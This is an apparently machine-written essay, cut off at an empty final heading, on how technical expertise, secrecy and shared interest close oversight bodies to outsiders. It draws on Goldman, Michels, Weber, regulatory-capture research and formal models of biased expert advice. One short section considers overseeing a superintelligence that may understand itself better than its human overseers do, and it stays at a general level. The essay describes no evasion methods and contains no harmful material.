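# Technical expertise as a barrier that closes oversight bodies to outsiders

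## What it means for expertise to close an oversight body

Stuart Symington sat on the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without knowing how many atomic weapons the country had. He learned the number only when he joined the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, according to a newspaper account in the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*.

Governments set up committees, courts, agencies and boards to oversee technologies that can do great harm, such as nuclear power and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Good oversight requires people who understand the technology, and there are seldom many of them. The claim at issue is that the knowledge needed for oversight also restricts who can do it. A legislature that wants a reactor properly inspected has to call in reactor engineers. Legislators, courts and people who live next to the reactor may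 then be unable to tell whether the engineers are inspecting it properly.

The claim that expertise closes an oversight body is serious if it means that people with a legitimate stake in the body's work cannot get a seat, judge what the members do, or replace them. Closure in this sense comes in degrees, and its causes may have nothing to do with knowledge. Saying only that most people lack the skills to serve is trivial. Most people cannot inspect a reactor, and a body that seats only competent members may do better work as a result.

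### Insiders, outsiders and counter-experts

An oversight body is a committee, court, agency or board whose job is to watch the people who run a technology and stop them if necessary. An outsider is anyone with a legitimate stake in the oversight who belongs neither to the body nor to the profession it draws on. The public, the press, judges and most legislators are outsiders. Even Symington, a senior member of both the Armed Services and the Foreign Relations Committees, was an outsider on atomic weapons.

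Outsiders who cannot judge an expert's claim can look for a counter-expert, a person with the relevant technical knowledge who is independent of the body and willing to contradict it. Independence is the most important of these requirements. The philosopher Alvin Goldman shows why in *Experts* (2001), a paper on how laypeople can choose between rival experts. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if a thousand followers agree with the guru, a listener has no more reason to believe him than if the guru had spoken alone.

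Probability theory makes the point exact. Let H be the statement that a reactor is safe, X the event that one expert endorses H, and Y the event that another expert endorses it too. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a listener should give to H after hearing both are

prior odds × P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

The other expert's agreement changes the odds only through the last fraction. Suppose, for illustration, that the listener starts at even odds that a reactor is safe, and the expert who speaks first is three times as likely to endorse a safe reactor as an unsafe one. That expert's endorsement raises the odds to 3 to 1. If the other expert repeats a colleague's opinion 80 per cent of the time whether or not the reactor is safe, the last fraction is 0.8/0.8, and the odds stay at 3 to 1. If she has run her own tests, and would agree 90 per cent of the time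 about a safe reactor but only 30 per cent of the time about an unsafe one, the fraction is 0.9/0.3, and the odds rise to 9 to 1. Goldman also counts an expert who hears a colleague's reasons, tries out objections the colleague never considered, and ends up agreeing. But he thinks it extremely common for specialists in one field to take their views from the same few people, so the agreement of a board of twelve engineers from one laboratory may be little better evidence than the opinion of its most influential member.

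Besides expertise, overseers need to be willing to contradict the agency they oversee. A scientist whose next contract depends on the agency may see an error and keep quiet. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. This gap does not prove that sponsorship biased the results, since companies may have sponsored the more promising drugs. But readers can still check who funded a trial even if they cannot follow its data.

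An overseer is captured when it serves those it oversees instead of those it answers to. Carpenter and Moss (2014) use a narrower definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*. They count regulation as captured only if it turns away from the public interest and toward the industry "consistently or repeatedly" and "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The wider definition fits oversight of technology better, because overseers can come to favour an industry out of shared conviction, without any push from it. Hempling (2014), in *Regulatory Capture*, classes bribery and the promise of a later job as corruption rather than capture, so honest officials can be captured in his sense.

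This kind of closure is hard to measure. Daniel Carpenter concedes in the online magazine ProMarket that there are no agreed warning signs, and he suggests defining the public interest as whatever Congress has written into law. That standard gives odd results when the law itself requires an overseer to promote the industry it oversees.

### Four barriers

An entry barrier is what a person must know or hold to get a seat on an oversight body, such as training or a security clearance. A town that requires its building inspector to have an engineering degree excludes a builder with thirty years of experience. Goldman points out that credentials depend on agreement with the people who award them, because candidates pass by using the methods and accepting the facts that their examiners regard as fundamental. Requiring a credential may be sensible, but it gives the profession some control over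 who oversees its work.

An access barrier, such as classification or trade secrecy, keeps information from outsiders. For example, when the seller of a used car refuses to show the service history, a trained mechanic can learn no more from it than any other buyer.

A checking barrier is the inability to judge whether an expert's claim is true even when all the information is available. A patient may have the scans, blood tests and surgeon's notes and still not know whether the operation is necessary. The problem is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

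Goldman calls a statement esoteric when people outside the field cannot establish whether it is true. Some esoteric statements are unintelligible to laypeople, and a glossary will help with those. Others are in plain words, but laypeople still cannot check them. For example, a patient understands "this tumour will spread" but has no way to test it. Clear writing by experts therefore does less than one might hope to help outsiders check their claims.

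The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman disagrees, and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use: the arguments experts make to each other, agreement from further experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track record. A listener who cannot follow a dispute may still notice that one side answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman admits that this is weak evidence, because a practised debater can give the same impression. The listener also needs some knowledge to tell an answer from an evasion.

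He thinks track record may be the best of the five, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Only people with special training can now say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Somebody who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about the subject. Track record is less helpful for oversight, where the most important claims concern rare disasters. If engineers put the chance of a meltdown at one in a million per year, twenty years without one do little to confirm it, since that would be 98 per cent likely even if the true chance were one in a thousand per year.

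The replacement barrier is the inability to dismiss experts because nobody else can do their work. Many firms have had an employee who was very hard to fire because nobody else understood the old payroll software. Such an employee is indispensable, and the sociologist Robert Michels considered indispensability the main source of leaders' power over the members of their organisations.

Keeping the barriers separate matters because a remedy for one can leave another in place. Declassification removes an access barrier, but a citizen with the whole reactor file still cannot tell whether the cooling analysis is right. Training removes that checking barrier, but a newly qualified engineer cannot see the analysis without a clearance. A seat on the oversight body guarantees neither information nor understanding. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put American atomic weapons under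 civilian control, said in 1949 that he did not know how many bombs the country had, though he had just become chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, as the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) records.

McMahon and Symington could both have understood the number of bombs without knowing any physics. Their ignorance of it is therefore poor evidence that expertise closes oversight bodies, even though it comes from the kind of body where one would expect to find such evidence.

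Barriers to access, checking and replacement reinforce one another. When the data are secret, outsiders cannot learn the work by practicing on them. After a generation of secrecy, they will lack the skills to check the body's findings even if the data are released. The lack of trained outsiders also makes the current staff harder to replace.

### Rival explanations of closure

Three other things can shut outsiders out, and all of them tend to turn up in the same places as expertise.

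Secrecy rules withhold facts from experts and non-experts alike. When the law gives one body the sole right to inspect or to draft legislation, outsiders have no standing to act, however much they know. Symington met a milder form of this exclusion after he had his seat. At a hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, he complained that its rules kept members of the Armed Services Committees out of its closed sessions, whatever those members knew. The last possible barrier is an interest that overseers share with those they oversee. Overseers who want the technology to succeed have a motive to keep critics away, and they may sincerely regard the critics as uninformed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Joint Committee combined exclusive access to information, exclusive jurisdiction and a common commitment to nuclear power.

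When an oversight body that deals with a technical subject is closed to outsiders, the subject alone doesn't show that expertise closed it. Carpenter and Moss criticize similar inferences in research on regulatory capture. In one of their examples, an economist noted that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a cotton dust safety standard once they complied with it. He inferred that the firms valued the rule because it kept competitors out. Carpenter and Moss reply that he may be right, but that inertia or broad public support could also explain why the rule lasted. A plausible explanation is a reason to look for evidence that would be different if the explanation were false.

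The most useful evidence about why an oversight body is closed comes from cases where one possible cause is removed. If outsiders begin to contest the body's decisions soon after its files become public, secrecy was the main obstacle. If the body is still closed years later, secrecy cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison takes years because outsiders need that long to learn what the files mean, and secrecy may have prevented them from starting. Changes in the law allow a similar comparison. When a legislature gives another committee the same powers, that committee may start to reach its own judgements, or it may hire the same specialists and keep deferring to them, which would point toward expertise as the barrier.

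Whom a body turns away also helps show whether expertise is what closes it. A lack of technical knowledge handicaps a technology's supporters and critics equally, so if a body admits uninformed supporters and refuses informed opponents, the technical difficulty of its work is a pretext, even if its members believe otherwise. The strongest evidence that expertise closes a body would come from one with open files, no legal monopoly and no common interest with the industry, where outsiders still could not contest decisions until they had acquired the training. Few real bodies come close to that, and reforms rarely change only one of these conditions, so the effect of expertise is hard to isolate.

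### Where superintelligence comes in

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. If a human body oversaw one, outsiders would have to judge overseers with more expertise than their own, as they do now with nuclear regulators. The overseers would themselves be novices compared with the system they had to judge.

When the system under oversight is a superintelligence, the most knowledgeable party might be the system itself. Nuclear oversight had no real equivalent. A reactor is hard to understand, but no party to the dispute understands it better than physicists do, and it cannot argue for its own safety.

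The usual remedies may also stop working if the expert is a superintelligence. Goldman assumes that his novices stay novices because they lack time, money or ability. Outsiders facing a human expert often lack time or money, which a determined person can find, but people facing a superintelligence would lack the ability. They might still be able to check its answers, because judging an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it.

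Overseers might come to depend on a few specialists and on tools that only those specialists understand, which would shut outsiders out further. But if neither specialists nor informed laypeople could follow the system's reasoning, the gap in expertise between them might matter less.

### What the evidence can show

Theories of organisation, such as those of Michels and Max Weber, describe how specialists gain power over the people they serve. These theories can show that specialist knowledge might close an oversight body to outsiders, but not how often it does. Formal models of expert advice are more exact. A modeller can give the overseer full legal authority, leave out classification and calculate how much control the overseer would lose through ignorance alone, but the answer is only as reliable as the assumptions about what the expert wants.

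Insiders' predictions need more careful reading than they usually get. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission that regulated the railroads would grow more sympathetic to them with age. Writers have cited the letter ever since as proof of regulatory capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer expected. The physicist Alvin Weinberg's "nuclear priesthood", a permanent corps of guardians for nuclear technology, needs similar caution because it was a proposal rather than a record of what happened.

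The Joint Committee has a long record, but all the causes that could have closed it to outsiders were present together. Comparing it with a secret surveillance court and the AIDS drug trials, in which patients challenged the scientists, helps separate those causes, because the cases combined secrecy and technical difficulty in different proportions.

Experiments can separate the causes by giving the same documents and authority to judges with different levels of subject knowledge, then counting how often each group gets the right answer. This isolates the checking barrier but leaves out seats, clearances and dismissals. Those can be studied in the AI oversight bodies of 2025 and 2026, though the record covers only a year or two. There is no record for superintelligence, so any conclusions about it must be inferred from weaker systems and older institutions.

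## Michels and Weber on the power of specialised knowledge

Robert Michels wrote *Political Parties* (1911) to explain why organisations founded on equality come to be controlled by a few people. He took much of his evidence from the German Social Democrats, the world's first socialist party with a million members, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). The party believed in equality and elected its officials, so if members could control their leaders in any organisation, they should have been able to do so there.

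A party isn't an oversight body, but its members, like a legislature that appoints specialists, have the right to supervise work they do not do themselves.

### How members lose control

Michels begins by arguing that large organisations have to choose delegates, because ten thousand people can't debate in one hall or all investigate every quarrel between two members. *Oligarchy*, a reprinted selection from the book, shows that members at first control these delegates closely. An early league of Italian farm workers elected its chief only by a four-fifths majority, and its representative could not open wage negotiations without a written authority signed by every member. Any member could inspect the accounts at any time, which reduced suspicion and taught members bookkeeping, so that any of them could take over the leadership. Some early English trade unions chose their delegates in rotation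 or by lot.

These methods work only while the job is simple. As an organisation grows, its delegates need to speak well in public and know a good deal about law and business, so the members stop leaving the choice to chance and pick able people, who then get better with practice. Socialists who entered parliament spent years on taxation and foreign policy, while the members who had sent them there were busy earning a living. A party that fell out with one of these deputies could not quickly find a competent successor. Michels concludes that a leader's power comes mainly from being indispensable, which also gives him a security of tenure at odds with democracy.

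After that, supervision lapses. The rules still allow members to criticise and dismiss their leaders, but in practice members read summary reports, appoint an occasional committee of inquiry and leave everything else to salaried officials. Michels calls their control "purely fictitious". He adds that deputies describe simple matters in such technical language that nobody else can follow them. Deliberate or not, this prevents members from checking the deputies' work.

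Leaders who are hard to replace can use this as leverage by threatening to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in the Italian Chamber gave up their seats after a dispute with the rank and file over the general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them. Michels reads this as a show of power, but the voters, a much larger group than the party's members, may have agreed with the deputies about the strike. An incident from 1904 supports him better. Several deputies had voted against their comrades' wishes at a party congress and offered to resign when challenged. Their local parties forgave them because the parties did not want to pay for a new election or risk losing the seats.

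Michels knew that leaders had other advantages. Members were grateful to them and often glad to leave the work to someone else. Leaders also looked after one another, and in some German towns they took turns nominating each other as congress delegates. Michels still named technical indispensability as the principal cause of oligarchy, or rule by a few, but he never really showed that it mattered most. All the causes were at work in the same party at the same time, so no one can tell from its history how much each contributed.

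### The Berlin party school

Training is the natural remedy if members lack the skills to replace their leaders. In 1906 the German party opened a school in Berlin for people who wanted to work for the party or the unions. The party paid the teachers, and local branches supported the families of students who had given up their wages to attend.

Michels reports that of the 141 students of 1910-11, 52 were established employees of the labour movement, 49 got posts in the party or the unions directly after the course, and 40 had to return to manual labour. The school's first three courses had taken only 31, 33 and 26 students, so 141 is probably the total for all the courses up to then.

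Michels concludes that such schools unintentionally created a working-class elite and widened the gap between leaders and members. The school gave preference to people who already held office and turned many of the other students into officials. It also taught only a few dozen students a year, in a party with hundreds of thousands of members, so it made little difference to what the average member knew.

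The figures are less damning than Michels suggests. Of the 89 students who did not already work for the movement, 49, or 55 per cent, got a post, as the school intended. The 40 who went back to manual labour may have been even more valuable to the other members. They had learned how the organisation worked and did not depend on it for a living, so they could have served as counter-experts. Michels says only that people in their position tended to be discontented with the party.

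A school in Milan shows more clearly how access to training can narrow. In 1908, 112 of its 202 pupils were working men. Its governors later decided to abolish the diploma and add a course, with scholarships, open only to people who worked for a labour organisation or definitely intended to.

Leaders also used the members' lack of training as an argument for keeping rivals out. According to Michels, they claimed the right to reject newcomers whom the "inexpert and ignorant masses" might choose, to protect the party's theoretical standards. When young socialists formed their own movement, the party and union leaders set up a central committee to guide it and gave the young socialists four of its twelve seats. The leaders said that young people could not choose leaders wisely or control them. Some of these worries may have been sincere, but nobody seems to have tested whether the newcomers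 were less competent, and the leaders' claim to know better served as a reason to keep them out whether or not it was true.

### Weber's dilettante and the office secret

Max Weber was a friend of Michels and an editor of the journal that published some of Michels's early work on oligarchy. He liked the critical part of that work but thought Michels still expected too much of democracy. In a letter of 4 August, Weber (1908) told him that the "will of the people" was a fiction, comparing it to a will of boot buyers that tells the shoemaker how to do his job. He wrote that buyers know where the shoe pinches but never how to make it better.

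People who buy bad boots find out quickly, but people who rely on a government department may not notice its mistakes for years, and by then they may not be able to tell who was responsible.

Weber explained the power of officials in a chapter of *Economy and Society*, part of which appears as "Bureaucracy" in *Theoretical Genealogies*. A modern official works full time, has the files and has special training, usually confirmed by an examination. Weber thinks the official's political master is a dilettante facing an expert, whether that master is a king, a parliament or a people that can hold referendums and dismiss officials. Frederick the Great of Prussia had full legal authority, but his angry decrees to abolish serfdom came to nothing because his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

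Officials increase this advantage by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. Weber accepts that diplomats and armies need some secrecy, but he thinks officials extend it far beyond what their work requires. He calls the "office secret" the specific invention of bureaucracy. According to Weber, officials prefer a poorly informed parliament, as long as its ignorance suits their interests, and resist its attempts to get expert knowledge for itself. A ministry that wants money for new ships, for instance, will readily explain to parliament why the old ones are inadequate.

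If Weber is right, expertise and secrecy tend to occur together because experts who hold the files have both a motive to restrict access and the means to do it. A reform that opens the files may therefore not last if the same experts decide what to record and what to release.

### Whether indispensability gives power

Michels and Weber disagree about why experts have power. Michels thinks an organisation's members put up with a leader because they cannot replace him. Weber agrees that society depends on its officials more every year, but he denies that this dependence determines how much power they have. He argues that if it did, slaves would have held power in every economy that ran on their labour.

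Both men cite Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor who unified Germany. Michels describes how Bismarck got his way with the aged Emperor William I by repeatedly offering to resign, since the emperor couldn't run the government without him. Weber is more interested in what happened when Bismarck left office. To Bismarck's surprise, the ministers he had made dependent on him carried on as if a part in a machine had been replaced. This suggests that he was less indispensable than he and the old emperor had thought, though it doesn't prove that the ministers could match his diplomacy. A threat to resign works if the other side believes the person is indispensable, and Michels allows for this when he writes of indispensability "real or supposed".

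A small calculation shows what else such a threat needs. Suppose that a leader and his members disagree about something worth V to the members. Losing him would cost them L, and they think there is a probability p that he will leave if they refuse him. They do better to give in if

p × L > V.

If L is 100, p is 0.2 and V is 10, the expected loss from refusing him is 20, which is more than V, so the members give in. If they train a successor and L falls to 30, the expected loss is only 6, and they can refuse. A slave owner stood to lose a great deal if his slaves stopped working, but he used violence to keep p low. Slaves fled and revolted, so p was never zero, but they could not resign.

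Officials can resign, but losing one seldom matters much. Weber points out that a monarch can always replace a troublesome official with someone waiting for promotion. The state cannot do without its officials as a body, so the loss is large only if many of them act together. Michels similarly argues that party leaders always defeat the masses as long as the leaders remain united.

The calculation leaves out Frederick's officials, who let his decrees fail without threatening to resign. A slave owner could see whether the field was ploughed, but a king who depends on his officials for information may be unable to tell whether a policy was impossible or whether they quietly dropped it. Even an easily replaced official then has power, because his master does not know when to replace him. The formal models of biased advice start from the same gap in knowledge.

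Weber has the better argument. His example of slaves, who were indispensable but lacked power, refutes the general claim that whoever is indispensable has power. Indispensability gives people power only if they are free to withhold their work, can act together and have convinced others that they would be missed. Michels' party leaders met these conditions, so the example does not refute what he says about socialist parties. But Weber goes too far if he means that indispensability is irrelevant, since the officials he describes would have much less to fear from an angry minister who could not replace them.

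Michels' account implies that the most useful reform to an oversight body is to train people who can replace its experts. On Weber's account this is not enough, because outsiders also need a way to find out that the current experts are failing them.

### The printers who kept voting their leaders out

The best-known objection to Michels came from Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman in *Union Democracy* (1956). They studied the International Typographical Union, the North American printers' union, where two lasting parties competed for the top offices and sitting officers regularly lost. Nearly all other American unions at the time had a single group of leaders who seldom faced serious opposition.

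Lipset and his colleagues looked for the reasons in the union's history and the printers' way of life. Strong local unions had existed before the national one and kept much of their independence, so no central office controlled everything. Printers often worked at night and spent their free time with one another, in clubs, sports teams and lodges that the union's leaders did not run. Many ordinary printers learned to chair a meeting or organise a campaign in these groups. Printers were also literate and comparatively well paid.

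As a result, the gap in political skill between the leaders and the members was small. An opposition party could put up candidates able to do the job, and voters could dismiss a president without wrecking the union. In the calculation above, L was small. Officers also earned little more than working printers, so a defeated president could return to his trade without losing much money or standing. That gave him less reason to cling to office, an advantage separate from the members' skill and probably an important one.

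A union that keeps replacing its leaders for decades is enough to refute Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", but not a tendency towards oligarchy. The encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert* presents his thesis as the milder claim that strong oligarchic tendencies arise even in organisations committed to democracy. Lipset and his colleagues regarded the printers' union as an exception and doubted that many other unions could reproduce its conditions.

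The printers' example is of limited help in overseeing a difficult technology, because people can learn to run a union by running a bowling league but cannot learn reactor physics that way.

*Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), by Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill, looked for oligarchy where specialised training matters much less. It examined 683 wikis, which are websites that volunteers write and edit together, and found that they became more oligarchic as they attracted more contributors. This supports Michels' prediction about growth but fits poorly with his explanation, because writing for a wiki takes little training and most wikis keep a public record of every edit. Long-serving administrators probably know the rules better than newcomers do, but others could presumably learn them. An organisation can evidently become closed as it grows even when expertise and secrecy play little part.

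### Setting experts against experts

Weber thought the dilettante ruler had some defence against experts. Rulers had long relied on what he called collegiate bodies, councils in which several experts examined the same question before the ruler decided. The responsible experts submitted written opinions, and the other members gave reasoned votes. According to Weber, the ruler used this procedure to draw on the experts' knowledge while having them check one another. This works only if the experts form their views independently and are willing to disagree.

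Councils are also slow. Weber observed that they tended to disappear once rulers cared more about quick, unified decisions than about thorough preparation. He did not think one could generalise about how well they had worked.

Weber thought public criticism also helped rulers control their officials. In his view, a constitutional king often controls his officials better than an absolute monarch does, despite having less legal power over them, because he can learn from their critics, while the absolute monarch hears only what his officials tell him. If he is right, giving an overseer more authority may do less good than giving it another source of information.

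### Parliamentary inquiry

Weber set out his most detailed remedy in *Parlament und Regierung im neugeordneten Deutschland* (*Parliament and Government in a Reconstructed Germany*, 1918). He complained that the German parliament, the Reichstag, could criticise the government but had no means of finding out what it was doing.

In the English version in *Political Writings*, Weber distinguishes two kinds of knowledge behind the power of officials: technical knowledge, which comes from specialist training, and official information, the facts of particular cases that reach an official through his department. A deputy who lacks technical knowledge has trouble checking what officials tell him, and one who lacks official information has trouble getting the facts.

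To deal with the lack of technical knowledge, Weber wanted parliamentary committees to use experts to cross-examine officials under oath. He thought private advice from a specialist a deputy happened to know could never replace this. To obtain official information, a committee might also need to read the files, inspect places and question witnesses under oath. The Reichstag had neither these powers nor the power to cross-examine officials with experts' help, which in Weber's view condemned it to ignorance and amateurism. He saw no objective reason for the restriction and described official secrecy as ultimately a device to protect the administration from control.

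Weber did not expect deputies to catch up with the specialists. He wrote that a senior official always has an advantage over his minister in running the department, in England as much as in Germany, and he thought this was right. Setting political goals, in his view, required no expertise. Deputies could also learn a good deal from years of committee work, and Weber wanted professional members of parliament with their own offices and staff. They would need to hold inquiries only occasionally, because officials who knew an inquiry was possible would usually explain themselves without one.

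Weber also saw that a parliamentary majority might refuse to hold an inquiry, or arrange one that was sure to find nothing. He therefore wanted a minority of, say, a hundred members (about a quarter of the Reichstag's 397 seats) to be able to demand an inquiry. The minority would have the right to sit on the committee, ask questions and publish its own report. This part of the proposal deals with the possibility that overseers share the interests of the people they oversee, which is a separate problem from a lack of expertise.

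Weber wanted small committees, bound to confidentiality, to handle military technology and unfinished diplomatic negotiations, because he had seen discussions of submarine warfare leak after hundreds of people heard about them. This was a weakness in the proposal, since other deputies cannot easily tell whether such a committee is doing its job. The same problem later arose with the American committee on atomic energy.

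Germany's present constitution gives its parliament, the Bundestag, much of what Weber asked for. A quarter of the members can compel the Bundestag to set up a committee of inquiry, as the Federal Constitutional Court noted in 2016. The court has also stated that such a committee may summon civil servants and question them as witnesses.

The 2016 case shows how far these powers reach. A committee wanted to see lists of search terms that the American National Security Agency had given German intelligence to monitor communications. The government refused, and appointed a trusted expert to study the lists and report on them. The court held that the expert's report did not satisfy the committee's right to the evidence, but it let the government withhold the lists because the interest in secrecy outweighed parliament's interest in the information. The deputies had a strong legal right and an expert's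 report, and they lost because of secrecy rather than an inability to understand the lists.

Weber thought that private businesses knew even more about their own field than officials did, because an official who gets a statistic wrong rarely suffers for it, while a firm that miscalculates loses money and may go bankrupt. He also thought that firms could keep secrets more safely in their books than the state could in its files. Government measures often fail to achieve their aim because the businesses affected know more than the officials who drew them up.

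The right of inquiry that Weber advocated is a weaker remedy against firms than against officials. A committee can question an official under oath, but he can tell it only what he knows, and a firm may have told him very little. Weber also wanted inquiries to protect technical trade secrets for as long as firms and countries competed.

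## Formal models of an overseer who knows less than the expert

Frederick's officials could let his decrees fail because he had no way to check what they told him. A ruler in that position still learns something from his officials, but how much depends on how far their aims differ from his. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this problem mathematically, with a well-informed adviser and a less informed decision-maker who has full authority.

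### Why the expert can only give ranges

Suppose an overseer has to decide how long a reactor may run between inspections. The right interval is somewhere between zero and one year, and she thinks every value equally likely. An expert knows the right value. He wants the reactor to run a little longer than she does, and she knows how much longer.

If the overseer believed whatever number the expert gave her, he would add his margin to it. She would expect this and subtract the margin, so he would add twice as much, and soon she could learn nothing from an exact figure. But he may still be able to tell her truthfully that the interval should be "short", "medium" or "long". If the right interval is well inside the short range, saying "medium" would lead her to choose a longer interval than even he wants.

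In symbols, let s be the right interval, d the overseer's decision and b the expert's bias. Her loss is (d − s)² and his is (d − s − b)². When she hears a range, her best decision is its midpoint. If s lies exactly on the border between two ranges, the expert must be indifferent between naming one and naming the other, so his favourite decision, s + b, must be halfway between their midpoints. If the lower range has width u and the upper one width v, the midpoints are s − u/2 and s + v/2, and the point halfway between them is s + (v − u)/4. It follows that v = u + 4b: each range must be 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest has width w, then N ranges fill the scale when

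Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since w must be positive, the number of ranges is at most the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

If b = 0.05, or about 18 days, three ranges give 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is small enough, and four give 1.2, which is too large. The three ranges are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 wide, and the overseer responds with intervals of 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733 of a year. "Long" covers more than half the scale because the expert is most tempted to report it.

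The true value falls in a range of width w with probability w, and the average squared error within that range is w²/12, so the range adds w³/12 to her expected loss. Her total expected loss across the three ranges is 0.0159. Without any information she would choose half a year, and her expected loss would be 1/12, or 0.0833, so even biased advice removes about four-fifths of the loss. Once b reaches 0.25, only one range is left and the advice is worthless.

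The model also has equilibria with fewer ranges, including one in which the overseer ignores the expert completely, but both expect to do better in the equilibrium with the most ranges. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that equilibria of this form exist, and gave a correct proof.

### Why she would let him decide

The overseer could also let the expert decide. He would then always choose s + b, and her loss would be b², or 0.0025, which is less than a sixth of her loss with advice. She accepts a small, constant error but gets the benefit of everything he knows.

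In this example, the overseer does better to delegate to the expert than to ask for advice, at every bias for which advice is worth anything. With N ranges, her loss from advice is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, and when N is at least 2 the second term alone is no smaller than b², her loss from delegating. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a decision-maker does better to hand control to a better-informed agent than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large compared with her uncertainty.

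| Who decides | Loss if b = 0.05 | Loss if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer, without information | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Overseer, after the expert's advice | 0.0159 | 0.0833 |
| Expert | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Overseer, after learning the subject herself | 0 | 0 |

Learning the subject would reduce an overseer's expected loss by 0.0159 if she relies on the expert's advice, but by only 0.0025 if she delegates the decision to the expert. An overseer who delegates will therefore rationally stay ignorant unless learning takes very little effort.

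If the expert's bias then grows to 0.3, perhaps because he has started to look for work in the industry, the overseer loses 0.09 by delegating, slightly more than the 0.0833 she would lose by deciding with no information. If she found out, she could take the decision back, but his advice would now be useless. She would still lose 0.0833 because she lacks knowledge that she once had good reason not to acquire.

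The overseer might notice the drift without knowing any physics. If the right intervals still averaged half a year, the expert's average choice would have risen from 0.55 to 0.8 years, and she could probably see this from a handful of decisions. But he could reply that newer reactors are safer and can run for longer, and an overseer who has stopped learning cannot tell whether he is right.

The overseer could partly protect herself by limiting the expert's discretion. Suppose she lets him choose any interval up to 0.95 of a year. With a bias of 0.05, this lowers her loss slightly, to 0.0023, and if the bias grows to 0.3, the same limit keeps her loss to 0.068. To set the limit, she needs to know only the direction of his bias and the range of plausible answers.

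She could also restrict what he knows. *Informational control and organizational design* reverses Dessein's conclusion by allowing the decision-maker to limit the precision of the expert's information. Suppose the expert in the example learned only which tenth of the scale contained the right interval. Reporting the next tenth up would move the decision by 0.1, which is more than the 0.05 he wants, so he would have no reason to lie. Her loss would be 0.1²/12, or 0.0008, a third of the loss from delegation. In practice, however, few overseers can limit what experts such as reactor engineers learn about their own field.

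### Formal and real authority

Many oversight bodies approve or refuse what someone else proposes, rather than choosing a point on a scale. Suppose that plants have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the overseer's gain from licensing a plant is its score minus 0.6. She cannot see the scores. The expert can, and he wants to license every plant above 0.4. The plants he recommends average 0.7, so she does best to approve all of them, and those he rejects average 0.2, so she refuses them. Although she has the final say, the outcome is the same as if he made every decision. *Accept or Reject*, a paper on such yes-or-no decisions, likewise finds that when the decision-maker has no information of her own, informative advice leads to the same outcome as delegation.

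Her veto protects her only if his bias is extreme. If he wanted to license everything above 0.1, the plants he recommended would average 0.55, and she would do better to refuse them all. Dessein similarly finds that a decision-maker usually does worse by keeping a veto than by delegating, unless the conflict is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino 2007) disputes that delegation is better when the conflict is less severe.

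Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They credit the idea to Weber's account of officials who control an administration they do not own. In their model, a superior and a subordinate look for a good project among several that look identical at first. Some would be disastrous, so neither will pick one at random. The superior has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. Each can raise that probability by working harder. If the superior is informed, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because it will probably be better for her than doing nothing.

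If E is 0.1 and e is 0.8, for instance, the overseer makes the choice 10 per cent of the time, the expert makes it 72 per cent, and nothing happens in the remaining 18 per cent. Yet the overseer holds all the formal authority. An outsider who won a seat on an oversight body without learning its subject would be in the same position.

The model also gives her reason to do less work as he becomes more reliable. Let B be the value to her of her favourite project, and α the fraction of that value she expects from his favourite. Leaving aside the cost of the effort, her gain from becoming informed is

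(1 − αe)B.

If the overseer has no expert, e is 0 and the gain is B. If she has an expert and α and e are both 0.9, the gain falls to 0.19B, so a capable and fairly loyal expert removes about four-fifths of her gain from learning.

The superior's ignorance also has an advantage, because the subordinate works harder when she is less likely to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole conclude that well-designed organisations always give the superior more work than she can properly examine. This suits a safety regulator less well than a head office, since a project that the superior approved without understanding it may harm people outside the organisation.

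Subordinates can also affect how much their superior learns. In an extension of the model, the subordinate has information that would make the superior's investigation easier. If their interests differ enough, he withholds it, because an informed superior would overrule him. Weber's officials, who preferred a poorly informed parliament, behave like this subordinate. An agent who cannot be overruled does not have this reason to withhold information, so a body with more formal authority may receive less voluntary help from the experts it supervises.

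Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with monitoring, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement, and closer checks simply make people behave better. Checking whether engineers carried out a required inspection is monitoring. An untrained overseer is much more likely to end up with formal authority alone when the work goes beyond monitoring, such as deciding how often engineers should inspect.

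### When a second expert helps

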